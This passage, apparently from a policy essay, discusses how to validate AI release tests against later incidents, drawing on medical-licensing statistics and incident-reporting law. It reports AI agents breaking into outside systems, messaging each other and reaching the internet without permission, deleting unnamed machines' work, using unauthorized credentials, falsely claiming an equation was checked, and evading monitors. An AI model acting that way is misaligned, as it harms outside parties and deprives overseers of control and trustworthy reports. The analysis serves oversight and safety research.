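There had also been warnings about the agents apart from any formal test. In May, agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. In late June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing something similar, and the staff on duty decided they did not have to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. A more accurate test might not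 have prevented the attack if OpenAI had responded to its results in the same way.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often models break into outside systems while working on these hacking tasks. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. A test of the customer version might therefore have found almost nothing, while the same model remained dangerous in the laboratory. Testers need to report the conditions in which they measured a propensity score.

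### Which incidents become known

Comparing tests with later misbehavior requires a reasonably complete record of that misbehavior, and companies control much of the evidence, though OpenAI publishes some cases. Its report on GPT-5.6 describes the model deleting work on three virtual machines the user had not named, and using login details the user had not authorized. In another case, the model wrote in a research draft that it had checked an equation when it knew it had not.

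Outsiders have found other cases. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently also from OpenAI, had acted without permission.

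Counts of published incidents are a poor way to compare models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may have misbehaved more, or Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail to be included. Medical boards have the same problem when one state investigates more complaints than another, but they know how many doctors they license. Most outsiders don't know how many tasks a company's agents have carried out, so they cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate.

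Forecasts for newer models will be harder to check if their misbehavior becomes harder to detect. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that monitors have more difficulty detecting Astra's misbehavior. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to missed misbehavior, which the same monitor could miss again after release.

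## How an AI release test could be checked against outcomes

Researchers could check AI release tests against later outcomes, but they could not simply copy the studies of doctors, because there are too few models to compare, safeguards change what happens to the riskiest ones, and nobody keeps a complete record of incidents. The most practical approach is for a company to publish forecasts of a model's behavior before release, then measure the same behavior in the same way afterwards. This can show whether tests predict common misbehavior and near misses, but not directly whether they would catch a catastrophe.

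### How many cases a study needs

Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression*, give a formula for the number of people a study must follow:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [P(1 − P) × b²]

Here P is the share of people with average scores who have the bad outcome, and b is the logarithm of the odds ratio per SD. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real association (80% power).

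The odds ratio for discipline was 0.75 per SD on Step 2 CK, so b is −0.288. When an outcome is rare, 1 − P is close to 1, and the number of bad outcomes needed is about 7.84 / 0.083, or 95. If boards discipline 1.3% of doctors, researchers would have to follow about 7,300 doctors to see that many cases. Cuddy and colleagues followed more than 20 times that number of doctors.

Companies have released only a few dozen frontier models (the most capable of their time). Suppose researchers compared 40 of them and found that criminals had used four in serious attacks. By the same formula, they could reliably detect an association only if each additional SD on a hacking test multiplied the odds of such use by more than four. The British certification exams, which predicted sanctions better than the American licensing exam, had odds ratios equivalent to less than two.

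Measuring how often each model misbehaves would help more than recording only whether it ever caused serious harm. By Hsieh and colleagues' formula for correlations, 40 models would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.43 between test scores and rates of misbehavior, but detecting a correlation of 0.20 would take about 194.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the models as unrelated. One company's successive models share training data and methods, so 40 models may provide no more information than a much smaller number of independent ones. A test should also predict something that a model's general ability does not. Adjusting for general ability multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in test scores that general ability explains. Apollo's early-warning tests for scheming had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability,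 which gives an R² of 0.67, so a study of those tests would need about three times as many models.

With millions of uses of a popular model, researchers can estimate precisely how often it misbehaves, much as they could for one doctor with a million appointments. But to learn whether models with worse test scores misbehave more, they need data on more models.

### What zero incidents can prove

A company might see no serious incidents after a release and conclude that its test was right to clear the model. If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one incident. 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch,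 Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, and said that it works for samples of more than 30.

| Uses without an incident | Upper limit on the rate | Incidents this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 |

The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. Applied to the roughly 700,000 replies in OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, it would rule out any new kind of misbehavior more common than one in 233,000 replies. Williams and colleagues gave a looser limit of one in 35,000 because they allowed for missed cases and for as many as ten new kinds of misbehavior.

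*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as an estimate of the risk can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the test result with what people already know. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without an incident. The upper limit is 0.3%, but someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate about 0.1%. If 100,000 uses of very similar models had produced one incident, the combined estimate would be about 0.001%, almost the same as without the 1,000 new runs. Prior knowledge can also raise the estimate, so a clean test is less reassuring if the model has often cheated elsewhere.

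Real uses of a model are not independent, which makes zero incidents weaker evidence than the formula implies. Every copy has the same flaws, so thousands of copies can make the same dangerous mistake at once, unlike doctors. A user who finds a way around the safeguards can also post it online for thousands of others. Copies can influence one another too, as OpenAI's agents did when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

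Laboratory tests have a similar problem. A company might run 100 tasks 100 times each and report 10,000 runs without an incident, which suggests an upper limit of 0.03% on the incident rate. But if the model's behavior depends mostly on the task, the company has tested only 100 situations, and the limit is closer to 3%. That limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested.

### When safeguards hide the outcome

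Licensing studies have no outcome data on people who never pass. A study of AI models would have outcome data on many models that scored high, but only from after companies had acted to prevent harm.

Suppose ten AI models score high on a hacking test and ten score low. Without safeguards, criminals would use six of the high scorers and one of the low scorers in serious attacks. The companies add safeguards to the high scorers, which prevent criminals from using five of those six. Researchers would then find that one model from each group was used in an attack, and might conclude that the test was useless, even though the high scorers were more dangerous without safeguards. If the companies had instead held back all ten high scorers, none would have been used in an attack, and every correct warning would look like a false alarm.

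Safeguards change the relationship between scores and outcomes for high-scoring models. The correction for range restriction assumes that this relationship is the same for every model, so it does not account for the change. Researchers therefore need to know which safeguards each model had and when those safeguards changed.

Testers could also count attempts that the safeguards stopped. If a model refuses to help with an attack, testers could give the same request to a version without safeguards, in a closed laboratory, and see whether its answer would have worked. This would measure harm that the safeguards may have prevented, but some attackers would have given up or used another company's model anyway. The count would also miss any attackers who never asked because they expected a refusal.

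OpenAI has a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved security workers. The number of real flaws they find with it could provide another check on whether the hacking test measures a useful skill. That number would not show how often criminals would use the skill, because OpenAI chose these users partly for their trustworthiness.

Missed dangers are easier to study than false alarms. When a company releases a model with few safeguards because it scored low, later harm can reveal the mistake. Investigators should then rerun the original test, since the model may have gained new tools after release, as Astra did. If the model still scores low on the original test but succeeds with the new tools, the first result was accurate at the time but became outdated.

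Forecasters can handle such changes by limiting each forecast to a fixed period. Williams and colleagues specified that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the 7th to the 21st day after release. This made the comparison clear, but the forecasts did not cover the model's behavior six months later. A company would need a new forecast whenever it made a major change.

### Forecasts made before release

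A registered forecast should state the outcome, the period and a probability, such as a 10% chance that outside testers will find a serious way around the safeguards within three months. Over many forecasts, about a tenth of the outcomes that the company gave a 10% chance should happen.

Registration makes errors easier to find. OpenAI's researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of presenting made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, and they openly corrected it to 268. The mistake had made their simulation look better in comparison with the assumption that rates would stay the same.

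Every release test should be compared with a simpler way of predicting the same outcome. For a hacking test, this might be a forecast based only on the model's general ability or the amount of computing power used to train it. A test that predicts no better may still help engineers find particular weaknesses, but its score adds little to a forecast.

Chan proposes a check that does not require any harm to occur. A regulator looks at the tests a developer has already run and prepares new ones on the same subject. The developer reads a description of the new tasks and predicts which ones the model will complete, without being able to run them. The regulator then runs the tasks and compares the developer's accuracy with that of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. If the developer does no better, the regulator could demand more testing or block the release.

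This would show whether a company understands its model well enough to predict how the model will do on new tasks. But the outcome is still a test, so success would not prove that the company can predict what happens in public use. Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler than asking for predictions. A regulator would also want to penalize underestimates of danger most heavily, but a developer could then protect itself by always overestimating. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate.

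A company can compare its forecasts with outcomes only if it measures both in the same way. It has to use the same definition of misbehavior and the same grader, the person or program that decides which cases count. The grader can still be wrong both times, so someone has to check its decisions.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on tests of AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters most for rare events. Two graders who each flagged 1% of cases at random would agree on 98% of all cases, because both would call nearly everything harmless. For tests that decide a release, Caban recommends an agreement score of at least 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the survey does not show how common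 this omission is across the field.

Newer models may hide misbehavior better, so experts could also grade a random sample of cases before and after each release to see how much misbehavior the grader missed. If it missed more after the release, an apparent improvement in the model might be a measurement error.

### Near misses and staged access

Serious incidents are too rare for most studies, so researchers would have to use less severe ones, such as near misses in which an agent tries to enter a system without permission but fails. If near misses were 100 times as common as serious incidents, researchers could collect the 95 cases in the earlier calculation by the time about one serious incident had occurred.

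Checking a test against near misses works only if the same weaknesses cause both near misses and serious harm. The case for a shared cause is fairly good for agents that exceed their instructions, since impossible tasks seem to have contributed both to the attack on Hugging Face and to GPT-5.6 Sol's much smaller breach in a British government test. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, where the outcome depends on a person with harmful intentions and laboratory skills. A test that predicts how often agents delete the wrong files would be poor evidence about that threat. Researchers need a separate set of near misses for each danger, and some dangers may have almost none.

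With staged access, a company could give a model to a small group of users and compare their results with its forecast before expanding access. If the first group completes 10,000 tasks without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so a second stage of 100,000 tasks could produce about 30 incidents. The same number could occur whenever an incident-free stage is followed by one ten times as large. Staged access can therefore limit the damage from moderately harmful failures, but it offers little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

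A company could learn more by using a lottery to decide which applicants get early access. The organizations still waiting could use an older model with the same budget, which would provide the comparison that Project Glasswing lacked. This would measure how much the new model helps defenders, but not how much it helps criminals, because no company would knowingly include them.

### Retesting older models

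Researchers could also apply a new test to older models whose behavior in use they already know. These back-tests are fast and need no new incidents. But people who design a test after seeing the outcomes can adjust it until its results match, so they should build the test using some models and check it on others.

Back-tests could also show how far release tests tend to underestimate danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the most dangerous ability that testers manage to detect as a lower bound on what the model can do. In the simplest version of their model, the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger. The chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is then:

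1 − e^(−*kd*)

Here *d* is how far the model is beyond the threshold and *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. If we measure *d* in model generations and *k* is 1, the tests would catch 63% of models one generation past the threshold and 86% of those two generations past it. If the tests were twice as sensitive (*k* = 2), they would catch 86% of models one generation past the threshold.

Nobody knows *k* for real tests. If companies keep their old models, testers could begin to estimate it by retesting those models with today's prompts and tools and recording how much the scores rise. GPT-4 Turbo's jump in hacking scores shows how large the difference can be. The estimate would still be too favorable to the tests, because today's methods may also miss some abilities. The model of Bova and colleagues also places all dangers on a single scale, whereas a real system may be good at hacking and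 poor at biology.

### What reporting rules supply

Medical researchers could link exam scores to discipline because each doctor has a registration number, and regulators keep lists of doctors and sanctions. Researchers studying AI need to know which version of a model was involved in an incident, which tools and safeguards it had, and how many times people used it.

Linking an incident to the model that caused it can be difficult. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. If OpenAI had never made the connection, an incident database might have listed the attacker as unknown and shown no misbehavior by OpenAI's models.

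California has the most relevant reporting law so far, Senate Bill 53, which took shape before these attacks. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

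- theft of, or unauthorized access or changes to, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it

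The law supplies only part of what a study would need.

| Needed for a study | What California's law requires |
|---|---|
| Results of release tests | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Serious incidents | Confidential reports to the state |
| Near misses | No report, except for some cases of deception |
| Version, tools and safeguards involved | No specific entry on the incident form |
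| Number of uses | No report |

Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models inside their own companies, normally every three months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will combine the cases and remove identifying details, so the public will not be able to match incidents to the test results for named models. Only officials with access to the original reports could do that, and the law does not require them to.

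The first annual report may also contain very little. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Researchers know about all three incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

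Voluntary disclosure also lets a company influence what investigators examine. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They could explain much of the agents' behavior, but not how well the company had responded to earlier warnings.

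New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires such reports. If regulators define incidents by the harm they cause, as California mostly does, these rules will also leave out most near misses. Different definitions would make incident counts hard to compare, as counts are between American medical boards.

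In November 2026, a California state report recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt both recommendations, the same independent testers could examine a model before its release and follow its record afterwards.

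### Acting before the evidence arrives

Outcome data would come too late for a release test meant to prevent catastrophes. A study like those of doctors would need about 95 catastrophes, and even one would be too many. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in poor rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report supports California's law partly because the law should produce evidence for later rules.

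The need to act early is a good reason to use tests that nobody has yet checked against outcomes. Under the cost rule for pass marks, even a weak test can be worth using when missing a danger is far worse than a delay. But companies should not relax their precautions on the basis of a low score alone until the test has a record of predicting something outside the laboratory.

Checks on milder outcomes can still help with these decisions. If a test fails to predict how often agents enter systems without permission, there is little reason to trust it to predict a much larger attack by the same kind of agent. If the test succeeds, that is weaker evidence in its favor, because a catastrophe might involve abilities or circumstances that never appear in minor incidents.

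These checks would not have to delay a release. A regulator could require each developer to submit its forecasts with its test results and report the measured rates six months later.
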